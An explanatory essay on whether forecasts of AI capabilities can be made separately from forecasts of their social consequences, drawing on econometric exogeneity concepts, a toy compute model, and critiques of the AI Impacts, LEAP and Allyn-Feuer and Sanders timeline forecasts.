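# Can AI capabilities be forecast separately from their consequences?

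## What does the split separate, and when would it be sound?

Technology forecasters try to estimate when a technology will reach a given level of performance, how widely people will use it, and how that use will affect the economy and society. For artificial intelligence (AI), they often split this work in two, estimating when AI systems will be able to do something and leaving adoption, regulation and social effects to a later study that takes those dates as given.

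A forecaster can split the question of when AI will reduce the number of insurance claims handlers into two parts. She first asks when an AI system will be able to process a claim as well as a competent handler. She then assumes that such a system exists and asks how long insurers will take to buy it, trust it, fit it into their procedures and hire fewer people. The two parts require different knowledge, since an engineer who can judge the pace of AI research may know nothing about how insurers buy software.

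The two dates can also be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". In the study, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems able to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Both may be correct, because they are predicting different events.

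The split means forecasting capability first, on its own, and then forecasting the consequences given that capability. It lets specialists work on the part they understand, and it clears up disputes in which one person is talking about the invention and another about the layoffs. But it works only if nothing about the consequences would change the capability forecast.

### Capability, consequences and feedback

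A system's capability is what a competent person could get it to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An AI model that could process insurance claims, given suitable instructions and access to the files, has that capability even if no insurer has bought it. People who write surveys about AI tend to call this feasibility. Adoption means that people and organisations use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population or an economy over time. One insurer's purchase of the model is an act of adoption, and a rise from one insurer in fifty to forty in fifty is diffusion.

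Consequences are everything that follows from a capability in society, including adoption, diffusion, revenue, jobs, harm, law and public opinion. The social response consists of the consequences that are reactions, such as a new statute, a protest, a rush of investment or a company's decision to hold a product back.

Feedback is the effect of earlier consequences on later capability, and it can speed up or slow down capability growth. For example, the fees insurers pay for an AI claims system may fund the training of a stronger one. But a scandal over wrongly refused claims may lead a legislature to keep claims files out of training data, which may make the next system worse at handling claims.

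Sarma and colleagues use a finer division, with three stages:

- *Capability existence* is the first time a system with the given capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- *Operational deployment* is the point at which companies have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, before broad social effects appear.
- *Societal transformation* begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

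Deployment and transformation are both consequences in the vocabulary above. The gaps between stages have sometimes been long. Sarma and colleagues recount that sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. They doubt that AI will take that long, because developers can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment.

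The split can accommodate all of these influences because they run from capability to consequences. A forecaster who has already estimated when a capability will arrive can then ask how quickly that system would spread, and can predict rapid spread if the system is cheap, easy to install or good at installing itself. She has more difficulty with influences that run from consequences back to capability.

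Sarma and colleagues discuss those influences when they state their assumptions. They write that their analysis "largely assumes" that the current trajectory of investment, scaling and improvement will persist, though perhaps at varying rates. Scaling here means training larger models with more compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. They add that the assumption is not certain. AI research has been through "winters", periods when progress slowed, and they list conditions that could bring another: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash or regulatory intervention. They do not develop that scenario in detail.

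Of the items on this list, a technical plateau would come from the technology itself, while public backlash and regulation are social responses. Credit for AI companies depends partly on interest rates and partly on whether customers pay for AI products, which is a consequence of AI capabilities. So the study discusses when a capability will arrive while holding fixed several things that earlier AI systems could change. This is reasonable if readers remember that the date depends on that assumption.

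### Three claims that people run together

Someone who defends the split may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Forecasters can define capability and consequences apart from each other.
2. Forecasters can predict capability, given stated assumptions about what society will do.
3. Capability does not depend on how society responds.

The claim about definitions is the easiest to accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that some definitions of AGI describe capabilities and others describe economic effects. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes a capability, since it refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions name an economic effect, such as $100 billion in profits or 10 per cent annual growth in world output. A system could meet a capability definition even if its developer kept it in the laboratory and earned nothing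 from it.

A capability is harder to separate from its use when we measure it than when we define it. Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can establish the broad, real-world capabilities that cause most concern, so observers may learn what a system can do only after many people have used it. The capability is still distinct from its use, even if the evidence for it arrives that late.

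Accepting all this settles very little about forecasting. An ecologist can tell foxes from rabbits and count them separately, but still be unable to forecast the rabbit population over ten years without forecasting the fox population.

The claim about stated assumptions concerns conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated assumption holds. One example is "If spending on compute keeps rising at its recent rate, an AI system will be able to process insurance claims within seven years." Such a forecast can be excellent even where social response strongly affects capability, because the forecaster has assumed a particular response in advance. If spending then collapses, nobody can say whether the forecast was right, because it was about circumstances that did not arise.

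A conditional forecast can cause problems when its condition is vague or left out. The condition "no major disruption", for example, leaves open whether a two-year ban on new data centres counts. A minister or an investor who asks when a capability will arrive also generally wants an unconditional forecast, one that accounts for every possible disruption and response. Turning a conditional date into an unconditional one requires an estimate of how likely the condition is to hold, and where the condition concerns investment or law, that estimate is a forecast of consequences. This difficulty is especially clear in AI timeline surveys, where a few words in a question may set the condition for thousands of answers.

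Of the three claims, only the claim that capability does not depend on society's response would let a forecaster predict capability alone and give an unconditional date. It is also the only one that evidence could easily overturn. A single well-documented case in which public reaction slowed or redirected a technology would refute it as a general rule, though the effect might still be too small to matter in a particular forecast. The claim about definitions, that inventing a system is clearly different from using it, does not by itself justify a date that takes no account of use. Such a date also requires the claim about independence, which needs a separate argument.

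### Why the multiplication rule does not help

One apparent reason comes from elementary probability. The probability that a capability arrives and that certain consequences follow is equal to the probability of the capability multiplied by the probability of the consequences given the capability:

P(capability and consequences) = P(capability) × P(consequences | capability)

The vertical bar means "given". The right-hand side has the same form as the split, with a capability forecast followed by a forecast of consequences that takes the capability as given. The equation also holds with P(consequences) × P(capability | consequences) on the right. Because it is true of any two events, including events that influence each other, a forecaster can't use it to tell whether consequences also influence capabilities.

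Dates bring out what the formula hides. Write C₁ and C₂ for capability in years 1 and 2, and K₁ and K₂ for consequences in the same years. The multiplication rule then gives

P(C₁, K₁, C₂, K₂) = P(C₁) × P(K₁ | C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁, K₁) × P(K₂ | C₁, K₁, C₂)

Whether the split is sound depends on the third factor, the probability of next year's capability given this year's capability and this year's consequences. The split replaces that factor with P(C₂ | C₁), which leaves out this year's consequences, K₁. This changes the forecast if K₁ affects next year's capability, and otherwise makes no difference.

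Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system able to handle simple claims already exists, and that there is a 40 per cent chance of a public backlash against it this year. The chance that developers produce a system for complex claims next year is 30 per cent if there is a backlash and 80 per cent if there isn't. The overall chance of the stronger system is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 60 per cent. A forecaster may properly report this as her capability forecast, but she needed a forecast about public opinion, the 40 per cent, to calculate it. If she had assumed there would be no backlash, her forecast would have been 80 per cent.

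The combined forecast is also wrong. The true chance of a backlash followed by the stronger system is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. Multiplying the 60 per cent capability forecast by the 40 per cent chance of backlash, as though they were independent, gives 24 per cent. That is twice the true probability of the case a regulator might most want to prepare for, in which the public is angry and the technology advances anyway.

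### Three kinds of exogeneity

Econometricians, who fit statistical models to economic data, have long needed to know when they can study one variable while taking another as given. They call the variable taken as given exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the model, but for years they used the word loosely. Engle, Hendry and Richard complained in *Exogeneity* (1983) that nobody seemed to have proposed an unambiguous definition, and they distinguished weak, strong and super exogeneity, each of which justifies a different use of a model.

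In *Exogeneity*, a lecture at the University of Oslo, Nymoen (2014) works through the definitions for a system of two variables. Let X be capability and Y be a consequence, such as the share of claims work that insurers give to AI. The subscript t marks the year.

Yₜ = φ₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₀Xₜ + β₁Xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Xₜ = π₂₁Yₜ₋₁ + π₂₂Xₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

In the upper equation, this year's consequences depend on last year's consequences, capability this year and last, and chance (εₜ). In the lower equation, capability depends on last year's consequences, last year's capability and chance (ηₜ). The coefficient π₂₁ measures the feedback from consequences to capability. A positive value means that wide use this year raises capability next year, perhaps through revenue, while a negative value means that use leads to restraint.

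*Weak exogeneity* licenses estimation. The joint probability of X and Y splits into two parts, each with its own set of parameters:

f(X, Y; θ) = f(Y | X; θ₁) × f(X; θ₂)

Here θ₁ holds the coefficients of the consequences equation and θ₂ those of the capability equation. X is weakly exogenous if the quantities a researcher wants to know depend only on θ₁, and if neither θ₁ nor θ₂ restricts the values the other can take. She can then ignore the capability equation without losing information. For example, an economist can estimate how strongly employment has responded to AI capability so far without explaining why capability grew, even if π₂₁ is not zero.

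Whether the condition holds depends on what the researcher wants to know. In Nymoen's counterexample, the researcher is interested in the eigenvalues of the system, the numbers that determine whether a disturbance dies away or grows as it passes through both equations year after year. Because the eigenvalues depend on the capability equation too, an economist who asks whether AI revenue and AI investment will keep driving each other upwards or settle down needs both equations.

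*Strong exogeneity* licenses forecasting, and it is the condition that the split needs. X is strongly exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and if, in addition, Y does not "Granger-cause" X. Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a matter of prediction: Y Granger-causes X if past values of Y improve a forecast of X that already uses the past values of X. In the equations above, the requirement is simply

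π₂₁ = 0

A forecaster can then run the lower equation forward for as many years as she likes and feed the resulting capability path into the upper equation. If π₂₁ is not zero, this procedure works only for the first year. Next year's capability depends on this year's consequences, which she can already observe, but capability in the year after depends on next year's consequences, which she has yet to forecast. From then on she has to run both equations forward together, one year at a time.

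Feedback also distorts estimates of the effects of a rise in capability. According to the upper equation alone, a one-unit rise in X changes Y by β₀ in the same year and by β₁ + φ₁β₀ in the following year, and each later effect is φ₁ times the one before. Nymoen shows that these figures are correct only when π₂₁ is zero. Otherwise the change in Y alters X, which changes Y again, and the upper equation alone omits that further change.

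*Super exogeneity* lets an adviser use estimates made before a policy to predict the policy's effects. Suppose a government plans to cap the compute that developers may use in training, and asks how the cap would affect employment. The adviser can combine the coefficients she estimated before the cap with the slower path of capability if X is weakly exogenous and the coefficients of the upper equation stay the same when something changes the lower one. In *Exogeneity Revisited*, Pearl (2010) objects that the 1983 definitions rest on probabilities that carry no causal information. He reduces the idea to P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x), meaning that Y behaves the same whether someone sets X to a value or merely observes it there.

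Nymoen notes that super exogeneity does not require strong exogeneity. A model with heavy feedback may still support sound advice about a compute cap if the adviser runs both equations and the upper equation's coefficients stay constant. Even without feedback, the advice may be bad because employers may respond differently once the cap exists. Nymoen adds that invariance is relative to the intervention, so the coefficients may stay constant under one kind and change under another.

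The Lucas critique gives a general reason to expect coefficients to change when policy does. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that people act partly on what they expect and that a new policy changes their expectations, so coefficients estimated under the old policy will mislead anyone who uses them to judge the new one. Insurers are a plausible example. If they expect a much better claims system every year, some will wait. Once a cap convinces them that no better system is coming for a decade, they have no reason to wait, and they may adopt the current one faster than past data would suggest. Nymoen describes a strict reading of the critique, on which coefficients never stay the same and nobody should base policy analysis on a conditional model. He himself holds that coefficients may or may not survive a policy change, and that researchers can test this against changes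 that have already occurred in their data.

A good forecasting record is weak evidence that a model can guide policy. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, question choosing a policy model by how well it forecasts, because statistical devices with no causal content may forecast best when no available model matches the process that produced the data. A straight line through past measurements of AI progress could be such a device. It may predict next year's systems very well but be useless for working out how a new law would affect them.

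When the forecaster extends the same line, she implicitly assumes that society will go on affecting AI development much as it has so far. Past AI systems earned revenue, attracted investment and met with some regulation, and all of this affected the measurements she draws the line through. The assumption can be reasonable, and it is weaker than the claim that society has no effect. It fails when society's response changes in kind, for example when a hostile government replaces a tolerant one.

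A statistical test cannot settle whether π₂₁ is zero for AI. Nymoen says that researchers can test for Granger causality in a stationary system, roughly one whose average behaviour does not drift over time. AI capability has climbed steeply over a few years, so it is far from stationary. A test also covers only the responses that occurred during the years of data. If no government has yet halted a large training run, the data cannot show what such a halt would do. The case for or against independence has to draw on other evidence, such as what drives technical improvement and how earlier technologies fared when the public turned against them.

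### An illustration with numbers

A toy example shows when feedback can matter and how much. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates of the actual rate of AI progress.

Suppose we measure AI progress by effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into a system, adjusted upwards for methods that get more out of the same hardware. Forecasters usually count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose it grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly fourfold, with 0.3 coming from better methods and cheaper hardware and 0.3 from rising spending. If AI systems become able to process insurance claims at 4.2 orders of magnitude above today's level, they will get there in year 7.

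Now suppose the early products disappoint. Customers cancel, investors grow cautious, and developers hold spending at its year 2 level. By the end of that year, effective compute has risen by 1.2 orders of magnitude. After that, only methods and hardware keep improving, at the same rate as before, so effective compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The remaining 3.0 take ten years instead of five, and the capability arrives in year 12.

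| Threshold, in orders of magnitude above today | Year reached if spending keeps rising | Year reached if spending stops rising after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 3.0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4.2 | 7 | 12 |

The forecasts for years 1 and 2 come out the same in both columns. After that the error grows with distance, according to a simple rule:

delay = years still to go when spending stops rising × (progress from spending ÷ progress from everything else)

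For the threshold at 4.2, five years remain at the end of year 2, and the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.3, so the delay is five years. The delay would be two and a half years if spending supplied only 0.2 of the yearly 0.6, and fifteen years if it supplied 0.45. Two forecasters who agree about the chance of an investment slump can therefore disagree about whether it matters, because they disagree about what has been driving progress.

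Commercial success also feeds back into progress. If the early products sell so well that the contribution of spending doubles to 0.6 after year 2, progress rises to 0.9 a year and the capability arrives about a third of the way through year 6. A forecaster who ignores feedback may therefore predict a date that is too early or too late, and she cannot tell which without some view of the consequences.

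"Year 7" remains a good forecast on the condition that spending rises. Suppose the forecaster gives the slump a 30 per cent chance and regards the original path as the only alternative. Her unconditional forecast is then a 70 per cent chance of year 7 and a 30 per cent chance of year 12, which averages year 8.5. The median, the date by which the capability is at least as likely as not to have arrived, stays at year 7 until the chance of a slump passes one half, then jumps to year 12. A forecaster who reports only the median can therefore leave out a substantial risk of a long delay.

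Whether the split is at fault depends on what caused the slump. If spending stops rising because of a banking crisis unrelated to AI, the capability is just as late, but no consequence of AI caused the delay. The forecaster could have allowed for such a shock without studying AI adoption. If spending stops rising because AI products disappointed their buyers, she could have foreseen the delay only by forecasting consequences before she finished forecasting capability.

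Whether a capability forecast can safely ignore feedback from consequences depends on how far ahead it extends. Consequences take time to appear, people take time to react, and their reactions take time to affect the money, chips, data and researchers that AI development depends on. A forecast that ends before these delays have passed can leave the feedback out. For instance, data centres already under construction will add compute for a while after investors lose enthusiasm. A forecast that extends well beyond these delays has to account for how society will react, however good its engineering analysis is.

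Short-term accuracy does not reveal this problem. The toy forecast is perfect at the end of year 2, but checking it then would reveal nothing about year 7. Lucas saw the same pattern in the economic models of the 1970s. Forecasters kept these models accurate by adjusting the equations in response to recent errors, and he thought his critique "of only occasional significance" for such short-term forecasting. Over longer periods, he wrote, ignoring the systematic sources of drift would lead to "large, unpredictable errors".

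He also warned against relying too heavily on the short run, because some policy changes alter behaviour immediately. His example was an income tax surcharge announced as temporary. Households that know the surcharge will soon end keep up their spending even though their after-tax income has fallen, so forecasts of consumption are wrong from the start. A government order to stop a training run would change AI development just as abruptly. A short horizon protects a capability forecast against slow responses, but the forecaster still has to judge how likely a fast one is.

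## What do AI timeline surveys hold fixed?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people at everything. Depending on the wording, the averaged answer was 24 or 93 years away. Both periods are long enough for AI's consequences to affect how its capabilities develop. Survey writers usually deal with this by telling respondents what to ignore, often in a phrase or two, and the meaning of the resulting date depends on those phrases.

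### Feasibility in the AI Impacts survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those contacted. They answered in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, so their forecasts were already two years old when the paper appeared in a journal. Opinion was already changing quickly when they answered. The survey's main forecast date was thirteen years earlier than in the previous round, in summer 2022. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

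In part of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments, would become feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. The researchers told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

This instruction removes less social influence from the forecast than it seems to, because it covers only the final year of work. If the leading laboratories all stopped training larger models from 2027 to 2032, they might still be more than a year from being able to build a laundry-folding robot in 2031, even if they wanted one. Without the pause, they might have built one by then. A respondent who expects such a pause should therefore give a later date, even if she follows the instruction exactly.

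The survey's broadest milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when machines, working unaided, can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to leave out tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." For this milestone, they also asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the HLMI date is a forecast conditional on that assumption.

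Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The condition is defensible because AI researchers, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI's path. Someone who understands neural networks but not politics can give a more useful answer if she can ignore wars and crises.

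### The gap between tasks and occupations

In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023), some participants answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a smaller group instead answered one about full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. The two groups' forecast dates were 69 years apart.

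| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines could do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Instruction to think of feasibility, not adoption | Yes | Yes |
| Assumption of no major disruption | Yes | No |
| Earlier questions about single occupations | No | Yes |
| Answers in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10 per cent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 per cent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50 per cent chance by (2022 survey) | 2060 | 2164 |
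| 50 per cent chance by (2016 survey) | 2061 | 2136 |

An occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates surprising and write that they do not know what accounts for it. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the difference in wording changed the answers. Respondents may instead see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. Grace and colleagues also suggest two other possible explanations, the disruption clause, which only the HLMI group saw, and the questions that came before FAOL.

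A rough calculation shows how likely respondents must have thought disruption was for the clause alone to explain the gap. A straight line between the two HLMI figures gives about a 30 per cent chance of HLMI by 2037, the year in which FAOL reaches 10 per cent. If both groups held the same view of the technology, but the FAOL group allowed for disruptions that would block it completely, that group would have to put the chance of such a disruption by 2037 at two in three to lower the forecast from 30 per cent to 10. A few respondents may have been that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average respondent was.

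The earlier questions could also have made the FAOL dates later. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought likely to be among the last that machines could take over. They would probably then start from that last date when answering the question about all jobs. Thinking about surgeons may also have reminded them of hospitals and medical boards, and so led them to consider adoption despite the instruction not to.

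Researchers can't separate these explanations using the survey because the differences between the groups always occur together. Everyone in the FAOL group read about occupations, answered the earlier questions and saw no disruption clause, while everyone in the HLMI group saw the clause but didn't read about occupations or answer the earlier questions. To measure the effect of the clause, AI Impacts would have to show it to a random half of each group.

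Grace and colleagues did randomise another feature of the wording. Half of the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, so a change in wording that had nothing to do with technology or society doubled the expected wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, cites this result in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) as a sign that most experts have not thought much about the subject. Only 7.6 per cent of the respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which supports this interpretation.

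Readers can also mistake full automation of labor (FAOL) for a forecast of adoption. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a survey of experts as giving a 50 per cent probability to "AI automating all human jobs by 2116". The definition requires only that machines could be built to do the work, so FAOL could arrive while every worker in the world still had a job.

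### Would a treaty count as a disruption?

The phrase "human scientific activity" suggests a disruption on the scale of a world war or a pandemic that closes the universities. On that reading, almost nothing aimed at AI alone would qualify. On a broader reading, anything that keeps AI researchers from their work could qualify. Most of the events that people who follow AI policy worry about or hope for could count as disruptions on the broader reading but not on the narrower one.

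A treaty is the clearest case. *First look* (Axios, 2026) describes a July 2026 report in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, instead of racing in secret as they do now. Physicists, biologists and most computer scientists would carry on as before. The deal would have a major effect on AI, but the governments that signed it would be unlikely to call that effect negative.

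The survey's respondents would probably disagree about whether a slowdown in AI progress counts as a negative disruption. Grace and colleagues asked 675 of them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate than the current one, and about 38 per cent chose a faster one. Respondents who would welcome a slowdown have little reason to class it as a negative disruption, so they should allow for it when they estimate a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while those who would regret it may leave it out.

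Whether a licensing law counts as a "major" disruption depends on what it licenses. If companies need a licence only to sell an AI system, the law does not change when HLMI becomes feasible. If they need one to train a large model, each application may delay them by months, and respondents have to decide how many months make a disruption "major". An investment slump is even harder to classify. Researchers would keep publishing, so scientific activity would continue in the ordinary sense, but developers would buy fewer chips. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a halt in the growth of spending delayed a capability by five years. A voluntary pause may not count as a disruption at all, because the scientists themselves decide to stop, and people do not usually call that disrupting their own work.

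Survey answers can depend on whether respondents count a treaty as a disruption. Suppose two respondents both give HLMI a 60 per cent chance by 2047 without a treaty and a 20 per cent chance with one, and both think a treaty has a 25 per cent chance. If only one of them counts a treaty as a disruption, that respondent answers 60 per cent, while the other answers 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. The published average mixes both kinds of answer in unknown proportions. Estimating an unconditional date would also require the chance of a disruption and a forecast for HLMI after one, and the HLMI question covers neither.

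### Wages and prices in a capability question

The words "more cheaply" make the definition of HLMI depend partly on human wages. Suppose a machine can do an hour of bookkeeping better than a human bookkeeper for $22. If bookkeepers cost their employers $25 an hour, the machine meets this condition. If earlier software has put many bookkeepers out of work, and the rest will now accept $18, the same machine fails. A consequence of AI has lowered the price the machine must beat, though its performance is unchanged.

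AI adoption may also raise the wages of workers it makes more productive, which would make them easier for machines to undercut. Strong demand for AI may raise the prices of chips and electricity, while heavy investment in factories may lower them. A respondent who ignores adoption, as instructed, still needs a view about wages and prices, and both depend partly on how many people have adopted AI.

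None of this matters much for a task that a machine can do at a hundredth of the human cost. It matters more where the costs are close, as they may be for physical work that needs an expensive robot, and HLMI has to cover even the most expensive tasks. A survey writer can remove part of the problem by fixing the human wage at its level in a given year.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a series of surveys of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In its first round, in 2025, panellists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. A system counted as having a capability if it could do the work reliably and its computing cost was no higher than the 2025 salary of a suitable professional for the same time.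 Falling wages therefore could not affect whether a system qualified, but chip prices could.

Panellists were instructed to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption", on the grounds that regulation, social norms and slow integration could all keep people from applying AI to tasks it was able to do. A careful panellist still had to think about politics, but only about its effect on developers. For example, a law that forbids hospitals to use a diagnostic system would not affect the forecast, but a law that stops a developer from training the system would, because the capability would then not exist in 2030.

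*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, details a dispute over how the results were reported. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The critic compared this to an election forecast. A prediction that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote does not mean that she has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

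Suppose a panellist is certain what AI will be able to do in 2030. She may still expect 20 per cent of her colleagues to vote for "rapid", because people judge the same systems differently. Her 20 per cent measures only the disagreement she expects, not any uncertainty about AI. People already disagreed in this way in 2025. The critic thought that even the slow scenario described something close to general intelligence, while a LEAP report author replied that some people believed the scenario had already come true.

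That author defended presenting the figures as probabilities, with the qualification that they were probabilities of a scenario being the best match, and pointed out that asking people to predict the panel's verdict allowed the institute to reward accurate answers. The institute nonetheless changed its wording in December 2025, and now reports that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Another drawback of a vote is that it mixes capability with use. Panellists will judge partly by the systems they have seen at work, so a capability that a company keeps in its laboratory may win few votes.

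LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), explicitly requires the system to be commercially available. The system must also beat a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least nine-tenths of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If a developer finished such a system in 2035 but could not sell it until 2040 because of a licensing dispute, AGI would arrive in 2040 under this definition.

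Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance and a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and 2047. The similarity to AI Impacts' 2047 for HLMI means little because the two surveys define their milestones differently. LEAP's AGI does no physical work and may cost more than a person, which should make it arrive earlier than HLMI, but it must also be sold and recognised by a majority of the panel, which should make it arrive later.

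The 2050 date is conditional in a different way from the HLMI date. AI Impacts asked people to assume favourable circumstances, whereas LEAP asked them to assume that the event itself happens this century. Anyone with the 80 per cent figure can remove LEAP's condition by multiplying:

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year t | AGI before 2100)

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI comes before 2100 | Unconditional chance by then |
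|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median is the year in which the last column reaches 50 per cent. For that, the middle column has to reach 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which is halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises in a straight line between those years, the unconditional median falls around 2057. The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", so a reader who overlooks the condition would place the unconditional median about seven years too early.

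The figure of 2057 is approximate because the 80 per cent and the dates are medians of separate questions, and the middle expert on one may not be the middle expert on the other. The institute could get a better estimate by converting each panellist's answers and then taking the median. The figure also depends on the overall chance of AGI. With the same conditional dates, a 90 per cent chance gives about 2053 and a 70 per cent chance about 2063. If the chance is below 50 per cent, there is no median date this century.

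The remaining 20 per cent covers every way AGI could fail to arrive by 2100, including technical failure, a lasting ban and a panel that never agrees. The number does not show how panellists divided it among these possibilities. In the next round, which the Forecasting Research Institute presents in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists separately estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. That gives one kind of disruption its own forecast, though a government could restrict a release without slowing the research behind it.

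### A forecast that puts a price on derailment

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) assigned a probability to each kind of disruption they considered. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which defined AGI as AI that could learn nearly all valuable tasks quickly and do them at roughly human cost or less. The two authors took this to mean systems already deployed at scale, so their milestone includes adoption. They listed ten conditions that must all be met by 2043, and five of these are that a particular disruption does not derail progress.

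| Possible derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Main reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | Fear for jobs, unrest and security worries push governments to act |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | Very capable but expensive AI may itself advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could halt most AI chip production, and rivals may lash out at the country that leads in AI |
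| Pandemics | 90% | Biotechnology becomes easier to obtain, so engineered diseases become more likely |
| Severe depression | 95% | One comes about every 200 years, and half of them would delay AGI past 2043 |

The chance of avoiding all five derailments is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 38 per cent, which leaves a 62 per cent chance of at least one. That is a little below the two-in-three chance that would explain the early part of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it covers six more years.

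Several of these risks are feedback from AI progress itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation because people will see capable machines getting cheaper and fear for their livelihoods. They also expect a greater risk of war because a country such as Russia might feel threatened by an American AGI. They treat a depression as an outside shock, since they base its probability on how often depressions have happened in the past.

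The other five steps concern algorithms (60 per cent), faster learning (40), running costs below $25 an hour (16), cheap and capable robots (60), and the mass production of chips and electricity (46). Their combined probability is about 1.1 per cent, which the derailments reduce to 0.4 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already think the technology is very unlikely to be ready, so the derailments hardly affect their practical conclusion. A forecaster who gave the five steps a combined probability of 60 per cent would end up at 23 per cent after allowing for the same derailments. Leaving out derailments therefore distorts a forecast by more percentage points when the forecaster is more confident about the technology.

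Critics object mainly to multiplying the probabilities of many necessary steps, which gives a low result for almost any subject. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that any such framework "is almost fated to produce low odds". Success at one step can also make up for weakness at another. For example, the world needs fewer chips if the software turns out to be very efficient. Derailments may also overlap, for instance if public alarm sets off several of them. If the five figures are read as separate risks, the chance of escaping all five could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if no two could strike together, to 70 per cent, if they would all strike in the same futures.

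Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that each of their figures already assumes success at the earlier steps. If so, the multiplication is exact, whatever the overlaps. It is less clear whether they actually estimated such figures. The 70 per cent figure for war should apply to a future in which regulation has not derailed AGI, and such a future might be unusually peaceful or unusually competitive. They defend the number by discussing how rival powers would react to AGI, but do not address that difference. They also treat each derailment as all or nothing. A law that delays developers by three years would prevent AGI by 2043 if it was otherwise due in 2042, but not if it was due in 2035.

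### Slowdowns in the AI Futures Project's models

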